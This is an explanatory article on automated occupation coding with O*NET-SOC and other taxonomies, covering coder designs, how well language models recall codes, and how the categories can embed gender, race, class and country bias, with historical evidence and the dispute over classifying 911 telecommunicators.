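# Bias in automated occupation classification with O*NET-SOC and other US-centred taxonomies

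## How software turns a job description into an occupation code

Occupation coding means matching a job description to a code in an official list of occupations, called an occupational taxonomy. The taxonomy is usually a hierarchy that gives each occupation a code, a title and a definition. An occupation coder can be a person or a program, and programs (automated coders) now do much of the work, using job titles, résumés, advertisements and survey answers. The taxonomy they use is often American. Bias can come from the taxonomy, which reflects one country's decisions about what counts as a separate, skilled or professional job. It can also come from the software, which learns associations between jobs and gender, race or class from its training text and the labelled examples developers give it.

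### Who needs the codes

People describe the same job in many ways, so raw titles are nearly useless for counting. National statistics agencies assign occupation codes to labour force survey answers before they report how employment is changing, and governments use those figures in industrial, fiscal and monetary policy. In *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) tested language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, on this coding task and report a substantial gain in accuracy.

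Health researchers code jobs so that they can link each code to a job exposure matrix, a table of how likely people in an occupation are to meet hazards such as welding fumes or silica dust. Coding by hand for these studies is slow. According to Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an experienced coder gets through about 2,700 job entries a month. Two coders given the same descriptions agree between 44% and 89% of the time, so a program's score against human codes depends partly on who did the coding.

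Social scientists assign occupation codes to large datasets. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) took occupation codes and other features from more than 155 million American job advertisements. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) uses coded résumés to study how job changes differ by gender and race. Recruitment sites also sort vacancies, often into their own categories. For *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 752.6 million Chinese advertisements from five platforms, and most already had a category. A site that also codes its job seekers can compare their codes with those of vacancies to decide who sees which vacancy.

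### The American taxonomies and their relatives

The US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) groups jobs by the work people do and the skills it takes. O\*NET-SOC is the US Department of Labor's more detailed version of it. The 2019 edition has 1,016 occupations. O\*NET, the programme that maintains the list, gathers data such as tasks and skills for 923 of them. The other 93 are military occupations and leftover categories with "All Other" in their titles.

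A code gets longer as the category gets narrower. Here is the one for Data Scientists, with the number of categories at each level of the current editions:

| Level | Data Scientists | Categories at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 15 | 23 |
| Minor group | 15-2 | 98 |
| Broad occupation | 15-205 | 459 |
| Detailed occupation (where the SOC stops) | 15-2051 | 867 |
| O\*NET-SOC occupation | 15-2051.00 | 1,016 |

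Major group 15 holds all computer and mathematical occupations. The Department of Labor adds the two digits after the point. The ending .00 stands for the SOC occupation itself, and other endings mark more specific occupations within it. For example, Detectives and Criminal Investigators have the code 33-3021.00, and the occupations within that group include Police Identification and Records Officers (33-3021.02) and Intelligence Analysts (33-3021.06).

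O\*NET also lists more than 56,000 job titles for these occupations, but a title often isn't enough to identify a single occupation. "Painter" could mean someone who paints walls or someone who paints canvases, and the SOC puts the two in different major groups.

Other taxonomies matter outside the United States. ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification, has 436 occupations at its most detailed level and is the model for many national lists. The European Commission's classification, ESCO, links up to 3,007 more specific occupations to ISCO-08. *JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of career histories from résumés, uses ESCO codes. Germany has the KldB (*Klassifikation der Berufe*), which uses five-digit codes whose last digit shows how demanding the work is.

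Researchers move between taxonomies using a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one to those of another. The crosswalk in *The Delegation Divide* (2026) connects 839 codes from the 2010 SOC to the 436 in ISCO-08, so many pairings cannot be one to one. A job with the same name may also differ between countries.

### From title dictionaries to language models

The oldest automated coders look up words. Version 2.0 of NIOCCS, a system from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, compared the words and phrases of an answer with stored ones and gave a code only when the match was close enough. Schmitz and Forst (2016), in *Industry and Occupation in the Electronic Health Record*, ran it on the answers of 359 working people from a community health survey in Illinois. At its strict setting, it coded about a third of them. Schmitz and Forst compared those codes with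 their own consensus codes using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 on the first two digits of the code and about 0.7 on the last four. When the two investigators coded separately, their agreement with each other was 0.84 and 0.58. These figures don't show that the program is the better coder, because it skipped two thirds of the answers, which were probably harder to code.

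A looser search can code more job titles, but more of the codes are wrong. *Occupation Coding of Job Titles* (Bao, Baker and Adisesh, 2020) presents a program for the Canadian taxonomy that tries progressively looser searches, from an exact match to a match on any noun in the title. The program found a code for all 566 test entries. At the most detailed level, 55.5% of its codes agreed with the manual ones, or 58.7% after an expert reviewed the mismatches and accepted some of the program's codes.

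Supervised classifiers learn which words go with which code from thousands of job descriptions, instead of following handwritten rules. Developers supply each description with a reference label (the code they treat as correct). SOCcer, a well-known American example, was trained on 14,983 hand-coded job titles and uses the title, tasks and industry to choose a code. Langezaal and colleagues list its accuracy at about 50% across the 840 occupations of the 2010 SOC. Rony and Patman (2025), in *Standard Occupation Classifier*, used full job advertisements instead of short survey answers and reached up to 61% accuracy at the most detailed level they tested.

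Occupation coding tools are usually tested on data from the same source as their training data. In such tests, existing tools reach 46% to 79% accuracy at the most detailed level of their taxonomies. When researchers tried three of them on job histories from a study of lymphoma in East Asia, accuracy fell to between 17% and 26%. Users with a new population should expect accuracy nearer the lower range until a test on local data shows otherwise.

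Another approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar uses lie close together. The software embeds the job description and every entry in the taxonomy, then picks the nearest entry. Training on better examples helps a good deal. Gnehm and Clematide (2025) used a language model to settle doubtful labels in a set of multilingual job advertisements and retrained their embeddings on the result, and accuracy rose from 37.2% to 58.3%. But texts with similar vocabulary can describe different occupations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of an advertisement for a "health-checkup client manager", a sales job, were clinical laboratory physicians.

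The newest coding software uses a large language model at some step. A model asked directly for a code may return one that does not exist. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* describes a repair that first looks up the invalid code in crosswalks from older editions. If that fails, it substitutes whichever of the 1,016 O\*NET-SOC titles shares the most words with the title the model gave. The resulting code is valid but may not fit the job.

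Having the model choose from a shortlist is safer. Langezaal and colleagues built a tool that retrieves 30 entries from ISCO-88, the predecessor of ISCO-08. A language model cuts these to five and chooses one. The tool repeats the model's two steps five times and takes a majority vote. On 36,062 entries from the same lymphoma study, it got 42.6% right at the most detailed level, well above the older tools. The study's human coding centres had agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time. Kononykhina and Jarck use a similar design to code survey answers from Afghan and Syrian refugees in Germany.

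Other designs change when the coding happens or what gets coded. *SOCbot* (2026) puts the model inside the questionnaire, where it can ask a follow-up question if the job title is too vague, and reports reliability comparable to that of trained coders. Chen and colleagues avoided coding individual titles almost entirely. They had a model match each platform's few thousand job categories once to O\*NET-SOC and to China's official classification, and each advertisement inherits its category's codes. This requires fewer matches than coding each advertisement, but one poor match affects every advertisement in that category.

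### One job title, three stages

*A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp, Lim and Lu, 2025) includes the full prompts for its coder, which makes the coder a good example to follow from start to finish. The input is a job title and an employer, in this case "records and evidence technician" at the Cobb County Police Department. The researchers wrote this case into the prompts to show the model what a good answer looks like, so the answers below are not test results.

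In the first stage, inference, the language model gets the title, the employer and a solved example. It writes a sentence about what the person probably does, then makes a first guess at the occupation. For the technician, the sentence mentions collecting evidence at crime scenes, identifying fingerprints and photographing evidence, and the guess is 33-3021.02, Police Identification and Records Officers.

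In the next step, retrieval, a separate embedding model converts the sentence and the guess into one embedding. The software compares this with the embeddings of all 1,016 O\*NET-SOC entries, each made from a title, a code and a description. It uses cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* equals (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|) and is closer to 1 when they point in more similar directions. The software keeps the ten closest entries. In the demonstration, these include detectives, forensic science technicians and fraud examiners, but also animal control workers and real estate appraisers.

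In the reranking stage, the language model receives the original title and employer again, along with the ten candidates. It ranks the candidates by fit, and the top one becomes the code. Police Identification and Records Officers rank first, forensic science technicians second and the real estate appraisers last.

Retrieval limits the shortlist to codes that exist. The descriptive sentence in the solved example is O\*NET's own definition of the occupation, nearly word for word, which teaches the model to describe jobs in the taxonomy's language. A text phrased like a definition will closely match that definition. But the title "records and evidence technician" doesn't mention fingerprints or crime scenes, and a person with that title could well spend the week labelling boxes and filing reports. When a title doesn't specify the duties, the method adds those that are typical according to an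 American definition.

The coder works well by the researchers' measure. They tested it on 11,920 job records from American résumés, 20 for each of 596 common SOC codes. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as its language model, it reached a precision of 0.81, meaning that its top code was right for 81% of the records. Lightcast, the labour market analytics company that supplied the résumés, had already coded them with its own proprietary algorithms, and its codes scored 0.63. Another language model, GPT-4o, picked the reference label used to score each record from the codes that the competing methods had proposed. Because each code had the same number of records, a very common job counts no more than a much rarer one, so 81% is not the share of American workers whom the coder would place correctly.

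Most of the gain comes from the taxonomy and the retrieval and reranking stages. When the researchers removed those two stages and kept only the first guess, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 49%, and Mistral Small, a cheaper model, fell from 77% to 4%.

### How much of O\*NET-SOC the models could recall

That collapse is consistent with the results when Achananuparp and colleagues tested seven models in October 2024. A typical question gave the title Data Scientists and asked for the eight-digit code. Others asked for the title that belongs to a code, gave half the answer as a hint, or offered five options. The table shows the models' accuracy at producing a code from a title without help, and their average accuracy across all the tasks.

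| Model | Full eight-digit code | Two-digit major group | Average, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 89% | 72% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 38% | 67% | 52% |
| Mistral Small | 22% | 74% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8% | 25% | 28% |

The models were much more accurate on broad occupational groups than on exact occupations. GPT-4o was correct 92% of the time on the American taxonomy, but in a preliminary check it produced complete occupations from ESCO, the European taxonomy, correctly only 1% of the time. ESCO has about three times as many occupations, but that hardly explains the gap. Software that relied on GPT-4o's memory to code jobs would have had a detailed American taxonomy to draw on and almost no European one.

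All seven models are now old. Achananuparp and Lim (2026), the conference version of the same paper, still uses GPT-4o as the expensive alternative to beat. Chen and colleagues asked six newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to give official codes from memory for the titles of Chinese job advertisements. The models' codes were invented or mismatched for 80% to 100% of the titles.

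The quiz used the taxonomy's own titles, whereas the Chinese job titles mix the occupation with the industry, the perks and sometimes a slogan, so the model has to work out what the job is before it can recall a code. Because of this difference, the newer result doesn't show that models have become worse, though it supports giving the model the taxonomy instead of relying on its memory. How well 2026 models would do on the original O\*NET-SOC quiz is still unknown.

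### A warning, and three questions inside it

In their remarks on ethics, Achananuparp and colleagues point out that language models carry biases from their training data and that O\*NET-SOC is US-centric. They write that such biases "can reinforce stereotypes or perpetuate inequalities", especially where people associate an occupation with a race, gender or social class. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a hiring platform relies too heavily on occupation-coding software, a résumé is assigned to the wrong occupation, and the applicant loses a job opportunity as a result.

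They did not test any of this, and they leave the problem to future work. Each of their test records held only a job title and an employer, so they could not compare groups of people. The warning is plausible, but it combines three claims that could be true or false independently and that need different evidence.

The categories themselves may be biased before any software runs. A taxonomy might have a dozen codes for engineers and a single code for all childcare workers, or it might rank a job as low-skilled because of who has traditionally done it. Software that assigned every code correctly would still reproduce these biases.

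The coder's mistakes may also affect some people more than others, even when the categories are sound. Error rates differ between kinds of work. Langezaal and colleagues' coder assigned the correct code to 70% of professionals but only 23% of skilled agricultural and fishery workers. It coded only 2% of bookkeepers correctly and classified more than half of them as accounting clerks, an occupation with very similar tasks at a lower skill level. The habits of the study's human coders may partly explain this. Because these figures compare occupations, they cannot show whether a woman and a man in the same occupation are equally likely to get the correct code.

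Biased categories and uneven errors can cause two kinds of harm, usually called representational and allocative. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. A labour market report would do this if its coder had filed women who manage restaurants under waitresses. Allocative harm comes from giving a group less of something, such as interviews, pay or services. If the same coder decided which vacancies those women saw, they might never hear of the management jobs.

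A wrong code does not always cause harm. Langezaal and colleagues' automated coder identified the exact occupation less than half the time, yet when they entered its codes into a job exposure matrix, the results correctly showed whether a worker had been exposed to a given hazard in 90% to 99% of cases. Neighbouring occupations often share hazards, and for most hazards, most workers are not exposed. But among workers whose expert-assigned codes implied exposure to aromatic solvents, the results were correct for only 73%, and the other 27% would have been counted as unexposed.

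## Checking the categories for assumptions about gender, race and class

Anyone can check a taxonomy for bias before running software on it, because the code lists, definitions, and employment figures by sex and race are public. *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), a notice from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal statistics, contains the SOC's official rule for grouping jobs. The rule does not take into account the workers' sex, race or class, so a good test of any category is whether it would look the same if different people did the job.

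Four features are worth checking: how finely the list divides work, how it ranks jobs by skill, how it words titles and definitions, and which jobs it puts side by side.

### Detail

Occupational classifications can give some workers a precise category and put others in a catch-all. *Sex, Race, and Class Bias in Census Bureau Reporting of Occupations* (Oliver, 1974) describes a report on earnings from the 1970 census that listed twelve clerical occupations for white women, seven for white men, three for Black women and none for Black men. Readers could not tell from the report whether any pay gap between Black and white clerical workers arose because they held different jobs or because employers paid Black workers less for the same jobs.

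Oliver then worked out how many people in each major group fell into the remainder, meaning that the report had no separate line for their occupation:

| Major group | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 12.6% | 53.4% | 15.3% | 28.5% |
| Managers | 12.3% | 86.0% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Clerical | 63.1% | 100% | 30.3% | 76.6% |
| Operatives, except transport | 97.4% | 99.0% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
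| Service, except private household | 66.3% | 85.9% | 0.9% | 10.9% |

The gap is most striking among managers, at 12.3% of white men against 86.0% of Black men. The level of detail also varied by class. Sociologists outside universities had their own line, although only 808 of them were white men, while more than half a million male assemblers were counted under "all other operatives". The size of an occupation doesn't explain these choices, because mine operatives had their own line even though there were three times as many assemblers. Not every difference favoured men, since the report broke down women's service work much more finely than men's.

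The problem was in the published tables, not the code list. The Census Bureau used one list of 441 occupations for everybody, and Oliver found no racial difference in detail on the census computer tapes, though some tables there still had fewer categories for women. The designers of the printed report chose which occupations to show for each group. A dashboard could create the same problem with an automated coder's output if it shows the ten largest occupations and groups the rest under "Other", since the ten largest will tend to be those of the majority. Oliver's remedy still applies, which is to give every group the same breakdown and, where space is short, to merge similar occupations rather than pick out one or two and lump the rest together.

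A code list can also be uneven in itself. The best-documented example is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), the Department of Labor's predecessor to O\*NET. Public employment offices used it to match applicants with vacancies. The fourth edition, from 1977, defined 12,099 occupations, and the National Research Council published a review of it in 1980. In one chapter, Cain, in *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, compares each category's share of the defined occupations with its share of workers. Dividing the first by the second gives a simple measure of detail, where 1 would mean that a category had exactly its share:

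| DOT category | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 23% | 2% | 11.5 |
| Benchwork | 19% | 4% | 4.75 |
| Machine trades | 18% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Professional, technical and managerial | 12% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Clerical and sales | 8% | 25% | 0.32 |
| Service | 4% | 16% | 0.25 |

The three categories at the top are mostly factory work. Together they held 60% of the occupations and about 12% of the workers.

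Cain argues that the level of detail depended on which workplaces the department's analysts visited to study jobs. In Cain's sample, 67% of the workplaces were in manufacturing, compared with 8% of all American workplaces. Retail had 29% of the country's workplaces but only 4% of the sample. Of the occupations, 29% were based on a single job study and 16% on none. If each study tends to produce a new occupation, repeated visits to factories will keep adding factory occupations. The previous edition also helped analysts decide what to study, so its emphases carried over.

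*Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Academies' review, notes that the DOT had 70 kinds of garment sewing machine operator under one six-digit code and six kinds of secretary under another, although the secretarial jobs seemed to differ from one another more than the sewing jobs did. Both were largely women's jobs, so the example shows a preference for factory work over office work, not for men over women. The committee had no evidence on whether production jobs really vary more than others, and it recommended research on the question.

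O\*NET replaced the DOT in 1998 with about 1,100 occupations, which removed most of that factory detail. The SOC is still somewhat uneven. Its 2018 list has just over 100 detailed codes for production occupations and just over 50 for office and administrative support. In the mid-2020s roughly 9 million Americans worked in production and 18 million in office support, so an average production code covers about 85,000 people and an average office code more than 300,000. Care work has no major group of its own. Six codes cover most hands-on care: home health aides, personal care aides, nursing assistants, orderlies, psychiatric aides and childcare workers. About 6 million people do these jobs, or around a million per code. Federal wage statistics combine home health and personal care aides, which is Oliver's problem again, because the published tables lose a distinction made in the list.

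Women hold most of the care and office jobs and a minority of the production jobs, so the comparison fits the suspicion that official lists divide men's work more finely. It doesn't prove it, because a large occupation may simply be uniform. Two OMB rules also affect how finely the list divides work. OMB adds a code only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect data on it, and it changes the list as little as possible so that statistics stay comparable over time. The second rule preserves old distinctions, including those from a more industrial economy. In 2024 OMB asked the public whether to merge some production occupations and whether to add one for care workers, and making both changes would narrow the gap.

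In *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database*, de Ruijter, de Ruijter and Jacobs (2009) tested whether their European team's database covered women's and men's occupations in equal detail. The database held about 1,500 occupations, with fuller information on 160 "key" ones. They called an occupation female-dominated if its share of women was more than 25 percentage points above the share in the country's whole labour force, and male-dominated if it was more than 25 points below. Across six countries, 49 of the key occupations were male-dominated and 37 female-dominated. The female-dominated ones had 2.55 million workers on average, against 1.84 million for the male-dominated ones, which suggests that the categories were coarser for women's work.

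The evidence is weaker than it looks because the team had sex and employment figures only for broad ISCO groups, not for the individual occupations within them. The average numbers of workers per occupation, multiplied by the number of occupations, add up to about 287 million, but the six countries had a labour force of about 123 million. Many workers must therefore have been counted several times, probably because the team gave every occupation the total for its whole group. The team had also chosen the key occupations partly for their size and gender mix, which affects any count of them. De Ruijter and colleagues warn that firm conclusions are difficult and ask for a repeat with better data. A repeat on the SOC should use employment by sex for each detailed code.

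Uneven detail also distorts accuracy scores. A program is unlikely to misclassify a childcare worker if one code covers them all, but it has dozens of similar codes to choose from for a machine operator. It would seem to serve childcare workers better, even though users would learn less about them from its codes. It helps to report accuracy at several levels of the hierarchy, along with the number of codes at each level.

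### Rank

Many taxonomies rank jobs by skill, explicitly or implicitly, and researchers use these rankings to judge whether someone has moved up or down. That judgment is circular if the rankings depend on who does the work.

Alba Edwards, who ran occupation statistics for the US censuses of 1910 to 1940, sorted occupations into skilled, semiskilled and unskilled. An excerpt from the book *When Women Didn't Count*, on the website of its publisher ABC-CLIO, quotes Edwards's own account of the method. Some occupations were technically skilled, but census takers had found so many children, young people and women in them "as to render the occupations semiskilled". Edwards accepted that some of the workers were skilled. (Census staff also questioned and changed individual women's records, which is a problem with labels and not with categories.)

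A historian who used these grades to ask whether women did skilled work would find that few did, partly because Edwards had downgraded occupations that employed many women, and more accurate coding would not fix this.

Skill also affects coding under the current SOC. If a job fits two occupations, OMB's guidelines tell the coder to choose the one that requires more skill, and to go by time spent only if there is no measurable difference in skill. Suppose someone looks after children for most of the day and also keeps the nursery's accounts. A coder who considers childcare unskilled will classify this person as a bookkeeper, while one who thinks it takes as much skill as bookkeeping will go by the hours and choose childcare. To check for this, a developer can ask where the skill ranking comes from and whether it draws on pay or the make-up of the workforce. Pay is a risky measure of skill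 because it may already reflect discrimination.

The DOT had a more elaborate ranking, in which analysts scored each occupation on how complex its dealings were with data, people and things. In the third edition, from 1965, the bottom of each scale meant "no significant relationship". According to Cain, analysts rated typists as having no significant relationship to things, while typesetting-machine tenders, who were mostly men, scored higher. Nursery school teachers and practical nurses were rated as having minimal or no significant relationship to data, people or things, and scored lower than dog pound attendants. Cain considers a few examples like these enough to justify the charge of sex bias.

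The department dropped the bottom category from the fourth edition and gave the affected occupations new scores. Cain measured the effect with an April 1971 government survey of 60,441 people whose jobs were coded under both editions, so any change in their scores came from the new edition. Apart from the changes forced by dropping the category, more than 90% of the scores stayed the same. The only substantial change was that women's jobs were rated more complex on the scale for things, mainly because of office machines. Typing went from level 8, the least complex, to level 2. On average, women in clerical and sales jobs were now rated as doing more complex work with things than men in the same category.

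Cain concludes that the new scores were "largely bias free", but notes that nobody can be sure without an independent measure of complexity. Men's jobs still scored as slightly more complex on all three scales, by about half a point for data and less for people and things. Cain attributes this to men and women doing different jobs. Men's and women's jobs required almost the same level of general education.

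This is good evidence that the averages no longer differed much, but weaker evidence about any particular job. The large gain came from recognising that typists operate machines, and a higher score for millions of typists could lift the average for women even if the scores of nursery school teachers stayed too low. The fourth edition also had a new source of error. One analyst made all the ratings for an occupation, whereas in the third edition different analysts had rated different traits. Cain suspects a halo effect, in which one judgement influences the next, because the ratings had become much more closely related. An analyst with a low opinion of a job could mark it down on many scales.

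The EurOccupations team asked outside experts to judge skill. Male- and female-dominated occupations did not differ significantly in the education needed to enter them, except in Spain, where the male-dominated ones needed less. But the experts thought people took less time to become competent in female-dominated occupations, and this held in France, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom even after the team allowed for education. These jobs may take less time to learn, or the experts may underrate what people learn in them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of learning time is the experts' opinion. Someone checking O\*NET's skill ratings has the same problem and needs a measure that doesn't depend on raters' impressions, such as how long new workers take to reach a normal standard of work.

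### Wording

The 1970 census categories in Oliver's tables include "craftsmen", "farm foremen" and "seamstresses". These titles imply which sex is supposed to do the job. The Department of Labor removed such language from the DOT in the same decade. The Manpower Administration's *Job title revisions to eliminate sex-and age-referent language* (1975) runs to 363 pages. SkillTRAN's *DOT*, a short history by a company that sells occupational data, dates gender-neutral titles throughout the DOT to the fourth edition in 1977.

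A list with neutral job titles can still rank jobs unfairly. The US Department of Labor's 1975 revisions changed titles in the third edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, but typists kept their low score for dealing with things until the fourth edition.

The wording of categories affects classification by software more than it affected classification by clerks. In a coder that uses embeddings, a title or definition that sounds male could make the entry a closer match for a man's description. This effect is a possibility rather than a measured result, but it is a reason to check the text. The first step is to search for titles with gendered endings or words for age. Official titles probably won't contain them, so the search should include longer lists of alternative titles, like O\*NET's. The SOC has a similar file of job titles, and OMB takes suggestions from the public for titles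 to add, move or delete.

Definitions can also differ in how specific they are. De Ruijter and colleagues cite earlier research in which descriptions of women's occupations tended to be general and those of men's occupations specific. To prevent this in their expert survey, they wrote 10 to 12 tasks specific to each key occupation. They also asked about the same 17 general competencies for every occupation, including communicating, coping with stressful situations and cooperating with colleagues, so that social skills would not be left out of the descriptions of jobs where people take them for granted.

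Developers can run a similar check on the SOC or O\*NET-SOC by counting the tasks and words in each definition, then comparing the counts for male- and female-dominated occupations of similar size. An SOC definition first lists the duties that every worker in the occupation performs, sometimes followed by duties that only some perform. If a skilled duty appears only in the second part, or nowhere, a retrieval coder has less text for identifying the people who do it.

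### Placement

How a job is grouped with others affects how people see it and which average it is counted in. The best-known current dispute is about the people who answer calls to 911, the US emergency number. The SOC classifies them as public safety telecommunicators in major group 43 (office and administrative support), along with receptionists, bill collectors and customer service representatives. Many want to be in group 33 (protective service), with police officers and firefighters.

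OMB declined to reclassify public safety telecommunicators in the 2018 revision. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Safety Telecommunicator Reclassification* (2024, updated June 2025) quotes the reasons. OMB held that "the work performed is that of a dispatcher, not a first responder". It believed that most dispatchers are not allowed to give care, talk callers through procedures or offer advice, and that separating them from other dispatchers would be confusing. The official account is that job descriptions from a range of call centres did not provide enough evidence for a change.

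People in the profession reply that OMB misunderstands the job. A former telecommunicator told Alaska Public Media that the work is "so not clerical", and described guiding callers through CPR by phone. Professional associations add that putting the job in the correct group would give the workers due recognition and make the SOC more accurate. The job is also changing, as newer systems let the public send texts, photos and live video to call centres.

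The two sides disagree about whether most telecommunicators give medical or safety instructions, which a survey of call centres could settle. The argument about recognition won't help the telecommunicators' case with OMB, because its notice rules out an occupation's perceived importance as a reason to change its code. The number of comments on a subject doesn't count either.

The dispute is about the content of the job and does not by itself prove gender bias. Gender does not come up in any of the arguments that the Congressional Research Service quotes. To show bias, someone would have to find that OMB had accepted a comparable, mostly male job into protective service on weaker evidence. The protective service group includes animal control workers and crossing guards, so its boundary is at least debatable. But OMB treats telecommunicators the same way as lorry and taxi dispatchers.

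An occupation's placement affects anyone who uses major groups to fill gaps in data. In May 2023 the average annual wage was $57,710 in protective service and $47,940 in office and administrative support. If a program estimated a telecommunicator's missing wage from the group average, the estimate would be almost $10,000 lower under the present office and administrative support code than under a protective service code. State and local governments decide whether to raise telecommunicators' pay, and according to Representative Norma Torres, who supports reclassification, a change in the SOC would have no direct effect on wages or benefits.

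Several bills in Congress address this. Two from 2025, H.R. 637 and S. 725, would require OMB to move the occupation to protective service within 30 days of becoming law. A third, H.R. 540, would only require OMB to consider a separate protective service code at the next revision, and to tell Congress why if it decided against one. Both House bills are called the 911 SAVES Act. Opponents say that a forced change would interrupt data series and interfere with a routine statistical process. After a team from Detroit's 911 centre went to Washington to argue for the change, Vincent (2026) reported in *The Metro* that the occupation was still in the same group as receptionists and bill collectors in June 2026.

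By October 2024, 25 states had passed laws or resolutions that treat telecommunicators as first responders or as another public safety occupation. In October 2026 the public employees' union AFSCME (2026) welcomed a Pennsylvania law that recognises the profession and widens its access to services. These measures don't alter the SOC, so a telecommunicator who is a first responder under state law can still be classified as office support in federal statistics. An automated coder that assigns telecommunicators to group 43 is following the SOC correctly.

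The next opportunity to change the categories is the 2028 edition of the SOC. OMB took comments from June to August 2024. It asked specifically about telecommunicators and a possible new occupation for care workers, because members of Congress had raised both, and it proposed keeping all 23 major groups. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the interagency committee was due to review comments and draft its recommendations through 2025. A second notice will contain those recommendations, but as of January 2026 it had no date. The final structure is due in 2027, for use from 2028. If this revision does not reclassify telecommunicators, they will have to wait about ten years for the next one.

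The U.S. Senate's *Recognizing the Role of Direct Support Professionals Act* (2026) would require OMB to consider a separate code for direct support professionals, the care workers who help people with disabilities in their daily lives. Like H.R. 540, the bill would not require OMB to create the code. A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full chamber on 14 September 2026.

Moving even one large occupation can change what the statistics show about women. The Census Bureau reorganised its categories between 1970 and 1980, and to bridge the two lists it gave about 120,000 records from the 1970 census a code from each. Rytina and Bianchi, in *Occupational reclassification and changes in distribution by gender*, an article from 1984, used these records to separate real changes in women's work from changes in the categories:

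| Women's share of the group | 1970, old categories | 1970, new categories | 1980, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 23.8% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Handlers and labourers | 8.3% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Executives and managers | 16.7% | 18.5% | 30.5% |

In the published figures, women's share of technicians rose by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 1980. More than half of that rise came from the new categories, mostly because they moved about 240,000 practical nurses from service work to the technician group. Among handlers and labourers, the new categories account for about four fifths of the apparent rise, partly because most packers and wrappers joined the group and 63% of them were women. The increase among managers was almost entirely real.

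The new categories barely affected the overall separation of men and women. With either list, about 75% of women in 1970 worked in occupations where most of the workers were women. Moving an occupation to a different major group doesn't change who works in it, so a measure built from detailed occupations hardly changes, but the share of women in a major group can change sharply. Users of automated coders will face the same problem when the 2028 SOC arrives. If they code one sample of records under both editions, as the Census Bureau did, they can tell how much of a change in a group's figures comes from the new list.

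## Using American categories for jobs in other countries

OMB revises the SOC for American statistics and has no reason to check how well it fits jobs in Ghana or India. The older *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* was also made for national use. Its first edition appeared in 1939, six years after Congress created the US Employment Service, and the National Academies note that millions of Americans were out of work at the time. O\*NET's staff still add occupations by watching the American economy, so a new kind of job in Lagos or Dhaka gets a code only if Americans do it too. The 2010 edition of O\*NET-SOC, for example, included 152 "new and emerging" occupations, which O\*NET researchers identified from changes in technology, law and business practice in the United States.

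Using American categories for jobs in other countries matters only where those jobs differ from American ones, and it can cause three problems. The American taxonomy may have no good code for a job, so the user needs a different taxonomy. It may have a code that describes different tasks, training or status, so the user needs local information about the work. Or a crosswalk may split one foreign code between several American ones, so the user needs to know how the local workforce is divided among those codes.

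### Jobs without a good American code

The SOC covers work that people do for pay or profit, so it excludes a family that grows maize mainly to eat. If software has to assign a code anyway, the two obvious candidates are "Farmers, Ranchers, and Other Agricultural Managers", which is in the major group for management, and the code for crop labourers, who mostly work for somebody else. Neither fits a subsistence farmer, who is not a manager or a hired worker. ISCO-08 has a separate group (63) for subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers.

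Countries that share an occupation code may not use it in the same way. Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2020), in *The Global Distribution of Routine and Non-Routine Work*, looked at how international worker surveys had coded people in farming, forestry and fishing. In Bolivia and Kenya, all of them were in group 61 (farming for the market) or group 63 (subsistence farming). In Belgium, Germany and Israel, all were in group 61. Belgium may have no subsistence farmers, but Germany has foresters, who belong in group 62, so coding habits or small samples must explain some of the pattern. The researchers judged the coding inconsistent and did not model the farming subgroups separately.

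Street traders share an American code with door-to-door sales workers and news vendors. ISCO-08 separates people who sell from market stalls, people who sell food in the street and people who sell other goods there. The American grouping matters little in a country with few street traders, but in a city where street trade employs a large part of the workforce, it hides distinctions much as Oliver's "all other" rows did.

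Some people have several occupations. A man might farm in the rainy season, drive a motorcycle taxi in the dry season and sell phone credit all year. Under the SOC's rule of coding the more skilled job, he would probably be classified as a driver, and the farming that feeds his family would be left out. Switching to ISCO-08 won't help if the questionnaire covers only a main job. It is better to record the hours spent on each activity and give each one a code.

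American categories can hide the differences between caste-linked work in India and American jobs with similar tasks. People from certain castes have long done most of India's sewer cleaning, latrine emptying and leather tanning, often because other employers would not hire them. A coder that followed the SOC definition for people who service septic tanks and clean sewer pipes would give the same code to an American technician with a pump truck and an Indian worker who climbs into the sewer with a bucket, despite the differences in danger, pay and stigma. India banned the cleaning of human waste by hand in a 2013 law, but the SOC code would not show which workers still do it.

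Separate occupation codes for particular castes would be a mistake, because the definition of an occupation should not depend on who does the work. A survey can instead record how the work is done, what equipment the worker has and the terms they work under, and ask about caste separately. There seem to be no direct tests of occupation coders on caste-linked jobs, so the size of the problem is unknown.

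### When the code fits but the work differs

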